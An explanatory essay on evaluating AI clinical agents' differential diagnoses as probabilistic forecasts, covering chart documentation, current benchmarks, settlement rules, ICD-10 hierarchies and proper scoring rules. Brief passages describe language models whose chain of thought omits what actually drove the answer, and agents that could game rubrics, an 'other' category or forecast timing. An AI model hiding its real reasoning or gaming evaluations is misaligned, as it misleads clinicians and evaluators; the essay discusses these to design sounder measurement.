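# Scoring differential diagnoses as probabilistic forecasts against confirmed diagnoses

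## Why a written differential diagnosis is hard to check

A differential diagnosis, or differential, is the set of conditions that could explain a patient's illness at a given moment. Chest pain may come from a strained muscle, pneumonia, a heart attack or a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot lodged in the arteries of the lung), and these can look much alike at the bedside. A clinician considers what could explain the patient's story and physical examination, then picks the questions and tests most likely to tell the candidates apart. Each result makes some conditions more likely and others less, and sometimes suggests one that nobody had thought of. The clinician stops when one condition explains the findings well enough to treat it, or when the dangerous ones are so unlikely that the patient can go home.

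*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient who had pain in the upper right abdomen shortly after surgery to remove the gallbladder. The paper's software, Decision2Care, is a clinical agent, meaning an AI system that gathers patient information, orders or recommends tests, and proposes diagnoses or treatment. From the history alone, it gave a probability of 0.89 to cholecystitis, an inflammation of the gallbladder, even though the patient's gallbladder had been removed. It gave 0.05 to pulmonary embolism, the correct diagnosis. The probability of embolism rose to 0.45 after a CT scan of the abdomen and to 0.96 after a CT scan of the chest.

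Clinicians keep a differential largely to avoid premature closure, which means accepting the first diagnosis that fits and no longer looking for others. In *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology*, physicians worked through cases of five hormonal diseases and got 52 of 111 diagnoses wrong. Eight of them missed a pheochromocytoma, an adrenal tumour that releases large amounts of adrenaline-like hormones. Premature closure was the main cognitive error in that case, and the most common wrong answer was atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that such a tumour can cause. A differential also helps clinicians keep dangerous conditions in mind when other diagnoses are more likely. Bleeding around the brain causes few headaches, for example, but a doctor who doesn't consider it won't order the scan needed to find it.

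### The act and the record

A chart doesn't reliably show which diagnoses a clinician considered. A clinician can type "pulmonary embolism considered, unlikely" without having considered it, and sometimes a careful doctor weighs the embolism, dismisses it for good reasons and writes nothing. This matters at morbidity and mortality conferences, where clinicians review missed diagnoses. They ask what the team knew at each step and why it did or did not order a test, and much of their evidence comes from the chart.

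Often the chart contains no differential to check. *Types and Origins of Diagnostic Errors in Primary Care Settings* (Singh, Giardina and colleagues, 2013) searched 212,165 primary care visits at two American health systems for diagnostic errors. Database queries identified patients who were hospitalized or returned unexpectedly within 14 days. Physicians reviewed those records and a sample of ordinary visits, and confirmed 190 errors. In 81.1% of these, the note from the original visit contained no differential.

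The 81.1% figure shows that, in most cases of confirmed error, the notes don't record which alternatives the doctor weighed. It doesn't show whether the missing differential had anything to do with the error, because Singh and colleagues give no matching figure for visits that went well. Notes from those visits may be just as thin. There is some reason to suspect this, because in *Medical errors in primary care clinics*, reviewers could not judge the diagnosis in 61.9% of records due to inadequate documentation, and some notes held only the presenting problem or only a diagnosis. Notes can also contain text that was not written for the visit. Singh and colleagues found that in 7.4% of the error cases, the practitioner had pasted earlier progress notes into the new one.

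AI systems remove the shortage of text, since a language model will write a full differential with reasons for every patient in seconds. But the model can produce "pulmonary embolism is less likely given the normal oxygen level" simply because such sentences tend to follow similar cases in the medical writing it was trained on. The obvious remedy is to read the model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before its answer, and see whether the embolism played any part in that reasoning.

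The written reasoning can leave out what drove the answer. The standard experiment adds a hint about the answer to a multiple-choice problem. As *Thought Branches* (2025) describes it, the hint shifts the model's answers even when its chain of thought never mentions the hint. A review of ways to grade clinical reasoning, *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), calls faithfulness (whether the stated reasons are the ones that produced the answer) the clearest gap in the field. It cites work by Afolabi and colleagues, who found that only about a tenth of the steps in a chain of thought individually affected the answer, and that removing steps improved predictions about as often as it harmed them.

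*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) interprets the hint experiments less pessimistically, arguing that reasoning which omits a cue may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, much as a doctor's note is. When the researchers sampled one model's reasoning many times, with a professor's opinion as the hint, the chance that at least one sample acknowledged the hint rose to nearly 0.9. Extra samples made little difference for two other kinds of hint. Models trained to reason at length may also do better. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which they were substantially more faithful than ordinary models, but the comparison covered only one kind of hint.

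The dispute hardly needs settling for a differential, because whether or not the omission is innocent, a reader cannot tell from the text which of the listed alternatives affected the answer. The *rubric landscape* review points out that a model can be complete and correct even when its stated reasoning did not cause its answer. Marking the text for completeness and correctness therefore does not show which alternatives mattered.

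### How evaluators score AI differentials today

Most evaluators still mark the text. The simplest measure is top-k accuracy, which counts a case as a success if the right diagnosis is among the first k entries of the list. Bao and colleagues report top-5 accuracy for Decision2Care, which scored between 85.7% and 100% in 11 of its 12 diseases. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to training, using a rank-based reward designed to push the right diagnosis to the top of the list.

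Other evaluators use a rubric, a marking scheme with points for features of the answer. *ClinDEF* (2025) gives ten points to a differential that lists at least three reasonable diagnoses, ranks them by probability, includes the conditions that are highly lethal but treatable, and gives evidence for or against each. Three diagnoses without a ranking earn eight points, and two diagnoses earn six. A differential that omits the most dangerous explanation of the symptom scores zero. *MedUPS* (2026) uses a second language model to mark clinical answers in general, not only differentials. The model grades each answer from 0 to 2 on correctness (weighted 3), specificity (1), grounding in the case (2) and completeness (1). The developers chose those weights in advance and did not test others.

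A rubric of this sort rewards good habits, and a list that scores ten points is probably better than one that scores lower. But its requirements are easy to meet in form. Any writer who knows the scheme, human or machine, will list an embolism and add a line of evidence about it to get the points.

Another method is list-matching, in which a judge compares the model's list with a reference list. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) uses this method with some safeguards against cheating. If the reference list has five conditions, only the model's five best-matching entries count, and the model loses a point for each entry beyond ten or twice the length of the reference list, whichever is larger. So a model that lists all five correct conditions and five wrong ones gets the same score as a model that lists only the correct five.

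Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) report the most widely covered result of this kind in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*. They put 21 language models through 29 published teaching cases, in stages from first presentation to treatment, and collected 16,254 responses. According to a press release from Mass General Brigham, the hospital system behind the study, all the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had all the relevant information. The paper reports failure rates "often exceeding 0.80" on differentials.

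Part of the gap between those two numbers comes from the marking. The cases used select-all-that-apply questions, and medical students matched each model's free text to the answer options. An answer counted as a failure unless it included every correct option and no incorrect one, so naming six of seven correct conditions counted the same as naming none. On the paper's more lenient accuracy measure, the models averaged between 0.81 and 0.90 across all question types. Differential questions still scored about 0.21 below final-diagnosis questions in the regression, a large gap that appeared across model families. The researchers had also switched off the models' optional reasoning settings and finished their analyses in December 2025, so the absolute figures are weak evidence of the best that current systems can do.

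The data do not establish Rao and colleagues' interpretation of the gap, which is that language models reason differently from clinicians, settling too early on single answers where clinicians preserve uncertainty. No clinicians took the test. A model also fails equally whether it names one condition too many or only one condition, so a high failure rate could result from listing too many conditions as well as too few.

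*From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026) provides better evidence that the early stages are the hard ones. Ling tested GPT-5.5 on 181 benchmark cases. After three requests for information of its own choosing, the model had the right diagnosis in 33.1% of cases. Ling then let it see the completed case, without the diagnosis, and select the most useful facts. Working from three of those facts, it was right in 73.5% of cases, so it evidently had the medical knowledge. A score on the finished case is a poor guide to the model's accuracy halfway through.

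### From a list to a forecast

None of these scores accounts for how likely the agent thought each diagnosis was. Suppose two agents see the same patient with chest pain and both write "muscle strain, pneumonia, pulmonary embolism". If asked for probabilities, the first would give 50%, 30% and 20%, and the second 97%, 2% and 1%. A scan then shows an embolism. Both agents get a top-3 success with the right answer in third place. If their wording is the same, a rubric gives them the same marks and a judge with a reference list finds the same matches. An evaluator working from the lists can't tell that the second agent was nearly certain of a wrong diagnosis. The difference matters for the patient, because a 20% chance of embolism is ample reason to order the scan and a 1% chance may well not be.

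Some recent systems do give probabilities. After every action, Decision2Care gives a probability for each of its 12 diseases and a probability that the patient has none of them. Bao and colleagues use these probabilities mostly for ranking. The true disease ranked first in the differential in 71.4% of runs on the history alone and in 93.3% after the work-up. They also asked the agent for its confidence in its final diagnosis, and tested whether right answers got higher confidence than wrong ones. Halving every confidence figure would not change the result of such a test. They leave calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, for later work. *DDX-TRACE* (2026) scores each diagnosis a model makes during a work-up, and uses the model's probabilities as weights in some of the scores.

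Others have graded the probabilities themselves. Ling had models spread their probability over a fixed set of candidates plus "other", and graded the results with two standard formulas, the Brier and log scores. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) takes each candidate's probability from the model's internal word probabilities at successive points in a case, and also checks calibration. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a diagnostic aid for clinics with few resources, and reports Brier scores and a calibration error of 0.275. This means that stated probabilities and observed frequencies differed by more than 27 percentage points on average. The developers call that moderate, but it is a lot for a number meant to guide a doctor. The idea long predates language models. *Assessment, Criticism and Improvement of Imprecise Subjective Probabilities* (2013), a reposted paper from the era of medical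 expert systems, applied the Brier score to such a system's probabilities and took its methods from the evaluation of American weather forecasters.

Under the proposal, an agent working with real patients would routinely attach a probability to each condition on its differential and keep a share for anything not on the list. A timestamp fixes these probabilities before anyone knows the answer, which makes the differential a diagnostic forecast. Clinicians then establish the confirmed diagnosis by a rule stated in advance, and a formula under which honest probabilities do best is used to score the forecast. Given enough patients, a reviewer can check whether embolism occurs in about 5% of the cases where the agent gave it 5%, but no outcome could show that the note "embolism considered" was false. The scheme resembles a student exercise called Diagnostic Forecasting. A short search of preprints,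 but not medical journals, found no published version of the whole procedure for clinical agents. The closest work, by Bao and colleagues and by Ling, used past hospital records and benchmark cases, where the answer was on file before the agent started.

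## Writing a differential as a forecast that can be settled

A 58-year-old arrives at an emergency department with chest pain. A clinical agent reads the history, the examination findings and the first electrocardiogram (ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity). It assigns probabilities of 0.25 to acute coronary syndrome, 0.10 to pulmonary embolism, 0.02 to aortic dissection, 0.45 to musculoskeletal pain and 0.18 to "other". Acute coronary syndrome is a sudden shortage of blood to the heart muscle. It includes heart attacks and unstable angina (a shortage that has not yet killed any muscle). An aortic dissection is a tear in the inner wall of the body's main artery. Musculoskeletal pain comes from the muscles, joints and cartilage of the chest wall.

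The five numbers add up to one, but they can't be scored yet because it won't always be clear which diagnosis was correct. Blood tests might show a heart attack, and a scan the next day might show that a dissection caused it by blocking an artery that feeds the heart. It would then be unclear whether the agent's probability for what happened was 0.25 or 0.02. The pain might also fade without anyone finding the cause. A reviewer who decides such cases after seeing the forecast is partly choosing the score, so the evaluators need to write down rules for them before the agent sees its first patient.

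### Locking the forecast

Troponin is a heart-muscle protein that leaks into the blood when the muscle is damaged. A forecast made before the first troponin result is harder than one made after it. The forecast's timestamp doesn't show what information the agent had. Suppose a nurse draws blood at 10:20, the agent locks its forecast at 10:40 and the laboratory reports the result at 11:05. The forecast must not use that result, even though the blood was drawn before the lock.

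Ling dealt with this by making a fresh call to the model at every step. Each call contained only the patient's first presentation and the facts obtained so far, not the model's earlier answers. A hospital would have to store a copy of everything the agent could read at the lock, because charts change afterwards, as when radiologists amend reports or nurses fill in notes at the end of a shift. The agent can revise its view as results arrive, but each revision is a new forecast with its own timestamp, and the old one stays on file. The evaluators should also tie the lock to an event, such as the filing of the first ECG, because an agent that chooses when to lock its forecast can wait until the answer is obvious.

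The forecast also needs a closing date, called the horizon. If the horizon is too early, it misses diagnoses that take longer to confirm, and if it is too late, it includes diseases that began after the forecast was locked. For example, a patient with clear lungs on Monday can have an embolism three weeks later, after lying in a hospital bed. It helps to ask only about disease that was present at the lock, and to use later findings as evidence of whether it was present then.

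### Patients with two diseases at once

Another patient, an older woman with fever, breathlessness and swollen ankles, has both pneumonia and heart failure, and the infection has probably made the heart failure worse. If the probabilities in her forecast must add up to one across pneumonia, heart failure and "other", an agent that is sure she has both can do no better than give each 0.5. An agent that is sure she has only one of them, but can't tell which, would give the same numbers.

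Evaluators can avoid this by asking a question with a single answer, such as which condition is the main cause of her breathlessness. The candidates then exclude each other, and their probabilities must add up to one. Alternatively, evaluators can ask for a yes/no forecast on each disease, then settle and score each forecast separately. The agent might then give pneumonia 0.70 and heart failure 0.60. These can add up to more than one because she may have both.

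Separate forecasts leave out how often the diseases occur together. If a patient's forecast is 0.70 for pneumonia and 0.60 for heart failure, the chance that she has both could be anything from 0.30 to 0.60. This can matter for treatment, since the fluids a doctor might give for a severe infection can worsen heart failure. An agent can instead forecast the combinations: both 0.45, pneumonia alone 0.25, heart failure alone 0.15, neither 0.15. These exclude each other and add up to one. But the number of combinations doubles with each added disease, reaching 1,024 for ten, so separate yes/no forecasts are usually more practical for patients with many illnesses. For a patient with sudden chest pain, asking for one main cause is reasonable.

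### Why the list needs an "other"

Suppose the chest-pain forecast had no "other" category and still had to add up to one. The four named conditions total 0.82, so the agent would have to scale them up to 0.30 for acute coronary syndrome, 0.12 for embolism, 0.024 for dissection and 0.55 for musculoskeletal pain. Each probability rises by 22% although the agent has learned nothing new about the patient. If the original probabilities were right, about 18 of 100 such patients would have something that isn't on the list. The scaled forecasts would predict 100 cases of the four conditions when there were only about 82, and the agent could not avoid this error by reporting honestly.

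Ling gave models candidate lists that included "other", but built each list from diagnoses that models had already proposed for the case and made sure that the right answer was among the 8 to 12 named candidates. "Other" was therefore never correct, and any probability placed on it was wasted. This is acceptable for Ling's purpose, which was to see how the same model's probabilities changed as evidence arrived. In a clinic, nobody can guarantee that the answer is on the list, so the score should partly measure an agent's skill at judging how much it may have overlooked.

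The probability an agent gives to "other" may depend on which diagnoses the list names. *Giving more detailed information about health insurance encourages consumers to choose compromise options* summarizes support theory, a theory from psychology which suggests that people may give a health event a higher probability when its components are listed. An agent that gives "other" 0.18 might give pericarditis, acid reflux, pneumonia and panic attack a total of 0.25 if the list named them.

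Ling's checks offer some evidence on whether language models are sensitive to the list of candidates. Across 120 test states, the model kept the same top diagnosis 75.4% of the time when Ling repeated the identical question, and 68.3% of the time when Ling swapped out the low-probability candidates. Most of the changes after the swap were therefore noise, and the list accounts for perhaps seven percentage points. Changing the order of the candidates had a slightly larger effect, with agreement of 65.4%.

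In practice, evaluators can fix the list of diagnoses and its order in advance, ask the agent for its probabilities several times, and lock the medians, scaled to add up to one. Ling did roughly this in a separate 50-case experiment, with four readings per state. Evaluators should also require the agent to name any condition it gives a probability above, say, 0.05. Otherwise "other" can become a vague category that is right too often, and an agent in training could learn to exploit it.

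### How specific the diagnosis has to be

"Infection", "pneumonia" and "pneumococcal pneumonia" (pneumonia caused by one common bacterium) can all be true of the same patient, but they are different forecasts, and an agent might reasonably give them probabilities of 0.80, 0.55 and 0.15. Every pneumococcal pneumonia is a pneumonia and every pneumonia is an infection, so the broader diagnosis is always at least as likely as the narrower one, and it is easier to get right. An evaluator who compares one agent's forecasts of "infection" with another's forecasts of particular bacteria will mostly measure the difference between the questions.

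People don't reliably follow this ordering when they estimate the probabilities one at a time. Arkes, Aberegg and Arpin (2022), in *Analysis of Physicians' Probability Estimates of a Medical Outcome Based on a Sequence of Events*, asked 215 physicians about outcomes that required two steps. The full sequence cannot be more likely than either step, but 78.1% of the physicians rated it more likely than at least one of them. Someone who makes this error could also give pneumococcal pneumonia a higher probability than pneumonia.

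A taxonomy removes the problem, because the agent forecasts only the most specific conditions and software adds up their probabilities. The usual choice is ICD-10, the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases, which hospitals use to code diagnoses. It is a tree with four levels: chapter, section, category and subcategory. For example, the chapter J00–J99 holds diseases of the respiratory system, and within it the section J09–J18 holds influenza and pneumonia. J11 is a category of influenza in that section, and J11.1 is one of its subcategories.

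Suppose an agent gives 0.15 to pneumococcal pneumonia (J13), 0.40 to all other pneumonias (J12 and J14–J18) and 0.10 to influenza (J09–J11). Pneumonia then totals 0.55, and the whole section (J09–J18) totals 0.65. If the agent gives another 0.15 to the remaining respiratory diseases, the respiratory chapter totals 0.80. *Harnessing Superclasses for Learning from Hierarchical Databases* (Urbani, Rousseau and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to image classifiers, assigning probabilities only to the finest classes so that each group's probability is always the sum of its members'.

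ICD-10 wasn't designed for forecasting, though, and has no single code for "infection". Tuberculosis is in the chapter on infectious diseases, while pneumonia is in the respiratory chapter. Evaluators who want such a group have to define it themselves. A radiologist did so for *Query-Focused EHR Summarization to Aid Imaging Diagnosis* (2020), arranging ICD codes in a tree under six headings that included infection, trauma and neoplasm (tumours). The finished tree had 3,310 nodes.

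Some codes also describe what the doctors found rather than what the patient has. J18 means pneumonia with no organism specified, and a patient with pneumococcal pneumonia (J13) will get that code if nobody identifies the bacterium. A forecast that separates J13 from J18 is therefore partly a forecast of laboratory testing. Unless every patient gets the same tests, it is better to forecast pneumonia without specifying the organism.

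### Credit for near misses

Calling influenza a viral cold is a smaller error than calling it a migraine, and a score that treats the two alike loses that difference. *H-DDx* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used the ICD-10 tree to give partial credit. It tested 22 language models on 730 cases from DDXPlus, a large collection of synthetic patients, and asked each model for the five most likely diagnoses in each case. It converted every diagnosis to an ICD-10 code, added the codes of all the groups above it, and compared the model's enlarged set with the enlarged set for the reference differential. The score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's codes that are in the reference set) and recall (the share of the reference codes that are in the model's set).

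The models did better on coarser questions, scoring around 60% for chapters, 40% for sections, 30% for categories and between 10% and 20% for subcategories. The new score also changed how the models ranked. MediPhi, a small model trained on medical text, was 20th of 22 on top-5 accuracy but 2nd on the new score. Lim and colleagues conclude that flat measures undervalue such models.

One of Lim and colleagues' examples casts some doubt on that conclusion. The patient had bronchiectasis, a permanent widening of the airways. GPT-4o listed it and scored 0.2069, while MediPhi left it out and scored 0.5714. Lim and colleagues attribute the difference partly to MediPhi listing pneumonia and bronchitis, which are in the same chapter as bronchiectasis. Both scores can be recalculated from the published codes. The reference differential expands to 13 codes. GPT-4o's list expands to 16, of which 3 match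 the reference, so its score is 2 × 3 / (13 + 16) = 0.2069. MediPhi's list expands to 15, of which 8 match, so its score is 2 × 8 / (13 + 15) = 0.5714.

Both models got the respiratory chapter and the section that contains bronchiectasis. MediPhi's advantage came from bronchitis, lung cancer and tuberculosis, which were also on the reference list. So the gap in this case comes from agreement with somebody else's differential, not from closeness to the patient's actual disease.

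How close two diagnoses are in the tree is also only a rough guide to how similar they are clinically. Lim and colleagues' software coded musculoskeletal chest pain as R07.82, in the chapter on symptoms, and costochondritis (inflamed rib cartilage, a common cause of such pain) as M94.0, in the chapter on muscles and bones. Neither gets any credit when the other is the confirmed diagnosis. A heart attack, an embolism and a dissection are all in the circulatory chapter, so an agent that mistakes a dissection for a heart attack gets partial credit, even though the blood thinners used to treat a heart attack can make a dissection fatal.

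In the form that Lim and colleagues use, this kind of credit is not compatible with honest probabilities. Their models gave ranked lists without probabilities, and Hilfiker, Brack and Sterchi (2026) point out in *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* that hierarchical precision, recall and their combination are not proper scores. A score is proper if forecasters cannot expect a better result by reporting something other than what they believe.

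Partial credit can reward an agent for naming a disease it thinks is less than half as likely as another. For example, an agent that may name only one disease might believe that embolism has a 40% chance, and that bronchitis, asthma, bronchiectasis and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease have a 15% chance each. Naming embolism earns full credit 40% of the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 0.40. The other four diseases share a section, so naming bronchitis earns full credit 15% of the time and two-thirds credit the 45% of the time that the diagnosis is one of the other three, an average of 0.45.

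Attaching probabilities and weighting the credit by them doesn't help, because the agent would then do best by putting all its probability on bronchitis. *To Each Metric Its Decoding* (2025) separates the probabilities from the final answer. A model gives probabilities for the specific classes, and a separate decision rule turns them into whichever answer the metric rewards. The model can then report honest probabilities even if the final answer is chosen to score well.

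Partial credit can be made proper by applying the log score (minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened) at every level of the tree and adding up the weighted results. The weights on every path from the top of the tree to a diagnosis must have the same total. Urbani and colleagues prove that the unweighted sum is not proper when some diagnoses have more levels above them than others, as in ICD-10. J13 is a category with no subcategories, so a patient with pneumococcal pneumonia is scored at three levels, and a patient with influenza coded J11.1 at four. If an agent thinks that these two diagnoses are the only possibilities and equally likely, it minimizes its expected loss under the unweighted sum by giving influenza a probability of two-thirds.

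Hilfiker and colleagues propose an alternative based on distance, the Resistance score. It takes the average distance in the tree between the forecast's conditions and the true one, then subtracts half the average distance between two conditions drawn at random from the forecast. The subtraction offsets the penalty for admitting uncertainty and makes honest probabilities the single best report. They tested the score on images and on tracing the source of epidemics, not on diagnoses. Most evaluators could more simply choose two levels in advance, such as the specific disease and its group, and publish an ordinary proper score for each. An agent that gave pneumonia 0.55 but had the wrong bacterium in mind would then score badly for the specific disease but well for the group.

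### Matching free text to the confirmed diagnosis

By default, agents write diagnoses in free text rather than codes. In the H-DDx experiment, 22 models produced 80,300 diagnoses in 4,905 different wordings, which Lim and colleagues reduced to 1,507 codes. Their software looked up the 15 ICD-10 terms closest in meaning to each wording, and GPT-4o picked one. They built a single conversion table for all the models, so the same wording got the same code whichever model wrote it.

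On 101 diagnoses that clinicians had coded by hand, the software chose the right code 93.1% of the time, making seven errors. If errors are independent, about 30% of five-item lists will contain at least one. The main text describes all the errors as correct one level up in the code hierarchy, but the appendix lists three that aren't. The software twice put drug-induced acute kidney injury in the wrong section, and it once coded "transient fatigue" as a form of heat illness, which is in a different chapter. The reference codes can also be wrong. A table of example cases gives lupus the code M34, which belongs to systemic sclerosis (lupus is M32).

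A language model can judge answers without using codes, but what counts as a match can still be ambiguous. For the top-5 measure, Lim and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether each predicted diagnosis was correct. It accepted "acute pharyngitis", a sore throat, for a patient whose recorded diagnosis was upper respiratory tract infection. Ling told the grading model to accept standard synonyms and reject anything broader or narrower. Under that instruction the same answer should fail, since pharyngitis is only one kind of upper respiratory infection. Either policy is defensible, but evaluators have to choose one before they see the results.

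Matching errors do more damage to a forecast than to a list. Suppose an agent gives "heart attack" 0.60 and "other" 0.05, and the confirmed diagnosis reads "NSTEMI", a type of heart attack. If the software misses the match, the case falls under "other" and a good forecast gets a very bad score. Free text can also contain overlapping entries, such as "heart attack" and "acute coronary syndrome", whose probabilities someone has to merge before scoring. It is much safer to have the agent assign probabilities to a fixed list with written definitions. The agent can still use free text to name what it suspects under "other", where a matching error won't change the score.

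### A settlement rule for the chest-pain case

For the 58-year-old, a complete rule could read as follows.

1. The question is what caused the chest pain that brought the patient to hospital. Only one answer counts. If one condition led to another, the earlier one counts, so a heart attack caused by a dissection settles as a dissection.
2. The software locks the forecast when a clinician files the first ECG, and stores a copy of everything the agent could read at that moment. Results that arrive later are off limits, even if a nurse took the sample earlier.
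3. The patient must have had the condition at the lock. A clot that forms in hospital a week later doesn't count.
4. Follow-up closes 30 days after the lock. A research nurse collects the hospital records and any death certificate, and phones the patient to ask about care elsewhere.
5. Two physicians who did not treat the patient and cannot see the forecast apply the definitions below. A third decides if they disagree.
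6. If follow-up is incomplete and the records don't establish a cause, the physicians mark the forecast "unsettled" and give the reason. It stays in the published count, and nobody moves it to "other".

| Answer | Forecast | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Acute coronary syndrome | 0.25 | A rise or fall in troponin, with symptoms or ECG changes of reduced blood flow to the heart; or, if troponin stays normal, typical symptoms and a severely narrowed heart artery on angiography |
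| Pulmonary embolism | 0.10 | A clot in the arteries of the lung on a CT angiogram or at autopsy |
| Aortic dissection | 0.02 | A tear in the wall of the aorta on a scan, at surgery or at autopsy |
| Musculoskeletal pain | 0.45 | Pain that returns when someone presses on the chest wall or the patient moves, and no better explanation by day 30 |
| Other | 0.18 | Any other named cause, or complete follow-up that finds no cause |

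Another hospital might set some of these criteria differently. Evaluators covering more diseases could start from published guidelines, as Bao and colleagues did when they listed the characteristic tests for each of Decision2Care's 12 diseases. They used the guidelines to define their categories and caution that the guidelines are not universal requirements for a diagnosis.

Placing unexplained pain under "other" is a judgment call, and the agent has to be told about it because it changes what 0.18 means. Musculoskeletal pain has the weakest definition in the table, because no test confirms it and pressing on the chest can also hurt in someone who is having a heart attack. The agent gave this diagnosis its largest probability, but the physicians will sometimes record the wrong cause however carefully they apply the definition.

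## Scoring rules that reward honest probabilities

Once the physicians have confirmed the diagnosis in the chest-pain case, a formula called a scoring rule can turn that diagnosis and the agent's five probabilities into one number. The Brier score and the log score are both losses, so lower is better, and evaluators average them over many patients.

The choice of formula matters because a forecaster may learn to report whatever scores best, as meteorologists found early on. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, warned that forecasters could start "playing the system", since it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect the score than what the weather will be.

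Under a proper scoring rule, no report has a lower expected loss than the honest one. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected loss. If a rule is proper but not strictly proper, a false report can have the same expected loss as the honest one. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the same definitions for rewards instead of losses, which reverses only the sign.

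### Why honesty is the best report

Take a yes/no forecast of pulmonary embolism. The agent believes the probability is p and reports q. The outcome counts as 1 if the patient has an embolism and 0 if not, and the Brier score is the squared difference between the report and the outcome. The agent therefore expects a loss of (1 − q)² with probability p and a loss of q² with probability 1 − p. On average that is

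p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The agent's report, q, has no effect on the p(1 − p) term of the expected loss. The other term, (q − p)², is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so only the honest report minimizes the expected loss. An agent that believes the probability is 0.10 expects a loss of 0.0900 if it reports 0.10, 0.0964 if it reports 0.02, and 0.1000 if it reports zero.

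The log score is −ln q if the patient has an embolism and −ln(1 − q) if not. The expected loss is

L(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

and its slope with respect to q is

(q − p) / (q(1 − q))

The slope is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the expected loss is lowest when q equals p. An agent that believes the probability is 0.10 expects a loss of 0.325 if it reports 0.10 and 0.409 if it reports 0.02. A report of zero has an infinite expected loss, because the agent thinks there is a 10% chance of an infinite penalty.

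There are many other strictly proper rules, and a graph of expected loss against p shows how they arise. The honest forecaster's expected Brier loss, p(1 − p), forms an arch that peaks at 0.25. The expected loss from any fixed report q is a straight line from q² at p = 0 to (1 − q)² at p = 1, which touches the arch at p = q and lies above it everywhere else. Gneiting and Raftery prove that strictly proper rules in general have this structure, and that almost any arch that curves downward throughout produces one. For the log score, the arch is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory.

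Both scores also work for a list of mutually exclusive conditions. The multi-class Brier score adds up the squared differences across conditions, while the log score uses only the probability given to the confirmed diagnosis. The proof for the Brier score is almost the same. The expected loss is 1 minus the sum of the squared beliefs, plus the sum of the squared differences between reports and beliefs. Only an honest report makes those differences zero and so minimizes the expected loss.

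The original Brier formula is multi-class and runs from 0 to 2. With only two possible answers, it counts every error twice, once for "embolism" and once for "no embolism", so the score is double that of the yes/no version. Published Brier scores are hard to compare unless the reader knows which version the researchers used.

### Three scores that don't require honesty

Absolute error, which is the Brier score without the squaring, can reward dishonest reports. An agent that believes a diagnosis has probability 0.10 and reports q expects a loss of 0.1(1 − q) + 0.9q, or 0.1 + 0.8q. Reporting 0.10 gives an expected loss of 0.18, while reporting zero lowers it to 0.10.

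Another simple scheme gives one point if the diagnosis with the highest probability is right. The chest-pain agent gave musculoskeletal pain a probability of 0.45, so its expected score is 0.45 points. Its expected score would be the same if it reported musculoskeletal pain as certain.

Top-k accuracy has the same weakness. The agent's three most likely answers are musculoskeletal pain, acute coronary syndrome and "other", with a total probability of 0.88. Its expected top-3 accuracy is therefore 88% whether it reports its real probabilities or changes them to 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, which leaves zero for embolism and dissection.

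Absolute error is the worst of the three scores because it isn't proper. A forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting zero for any probability below one half and one for any probability above it. For a yes/no forecast, absolute error equals 1 minus the probability given to what happened, and Gneiting and Raftery show that the corresponding reward is also improper for forecasts of continuous quantities such as temperature. The other two scores are proper, because no false report beats the honest one, but they aren't strictly proper, because some false reports score equally well. Training an agent only on accuracy rewards it for putting its probabilities in the right order, even if their values are meaningless.

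### Scoring the chest-pain forecast by hand

The sums below take the agent's probabilities in the order of the settlement table. If the answer is embolism, the Brier score is

0.25² + (0.10 − 1)² + 0.02² + 0.45² + 0.18² = 1.1078

and the log score is −ln 0.10 = 2.303. If the answer is dissection, the Brier score is

0.25² + 0.10² + (0.02 − 1)² + 0.45² + 0.18² = 1.2678

and the log score is −ln 0.02 = 3.912. The other answers work the same way.

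| Confirmed diagnosis | Probability | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musculoskeletal pain | 0.45 | 0.4078 | 0.799 |
| Acute coronary syndrome | 0.25 | 0.8078 | 1.386 |
| Other | 0.18 | 0.9478 | 1.715 |
| Pulmonary embolism | 0.10 | 1.1078 | 2.303 |
| Aortic dissection | 0.02 | 1.2678 | 3.912 |

An agent that had no information and gave each answer a probability of 0.20 would score 0.80 and 1.609 whatever the diagnosis. If the patient has an embolism, the chest-pain agent does worse than that on both scores. This doesn't show that its forecast was bad, because it predicted an embolism in one of every ten such patients. If its probabilities are right, it will average 0.692 and 1.323 over many such patients, better than the uninformed agent on both scores.

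If the confirmed diagnosis is dissection rather than embolism, the Brier score is 0.16 higher and the log score is 1.609 higher. The Brier increase is twice the difference between the two probabilities, which is 0.08, while the log increase is the natural logarithm of their ratio, which is five. This distinction matters a good deal for rare diseases. If the agent had given dissection 0.002 and moved the remaining 0.018 to "other", the Brier score for a patient with a dissection would rise only from 1.268 to 1.310, but the log score would rise from 3.912 to 6.215.

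The Brier score also has a maximum of 2, which an agent reaches by being certain of a wrong diagnosis, while the log score has no maximum. If an agent assigns a condition zero probability and one patient in a thousand turns out to have it, the agent's average log score for the year is infinite. Evaluators can require a probability of at least 0.001 for every answer, which caps the loss at 6.9 but prevents agents from expressing a belief below 0.001.

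The log score also ignores how the agent divided its probability among the wrong answers. Suppose a patient has an embolism. One agent gives embolism 0.10 and each of the other four answers 0.225, and another gives embolism 0.25 and musculoskeletal pain 0.75. The second agent has the better log score (1.386 against 2.303) because it gave embolism more probability, but the worse Brier score (1.125 against 1.0125) because it put 0.75 on a single wrong answer.

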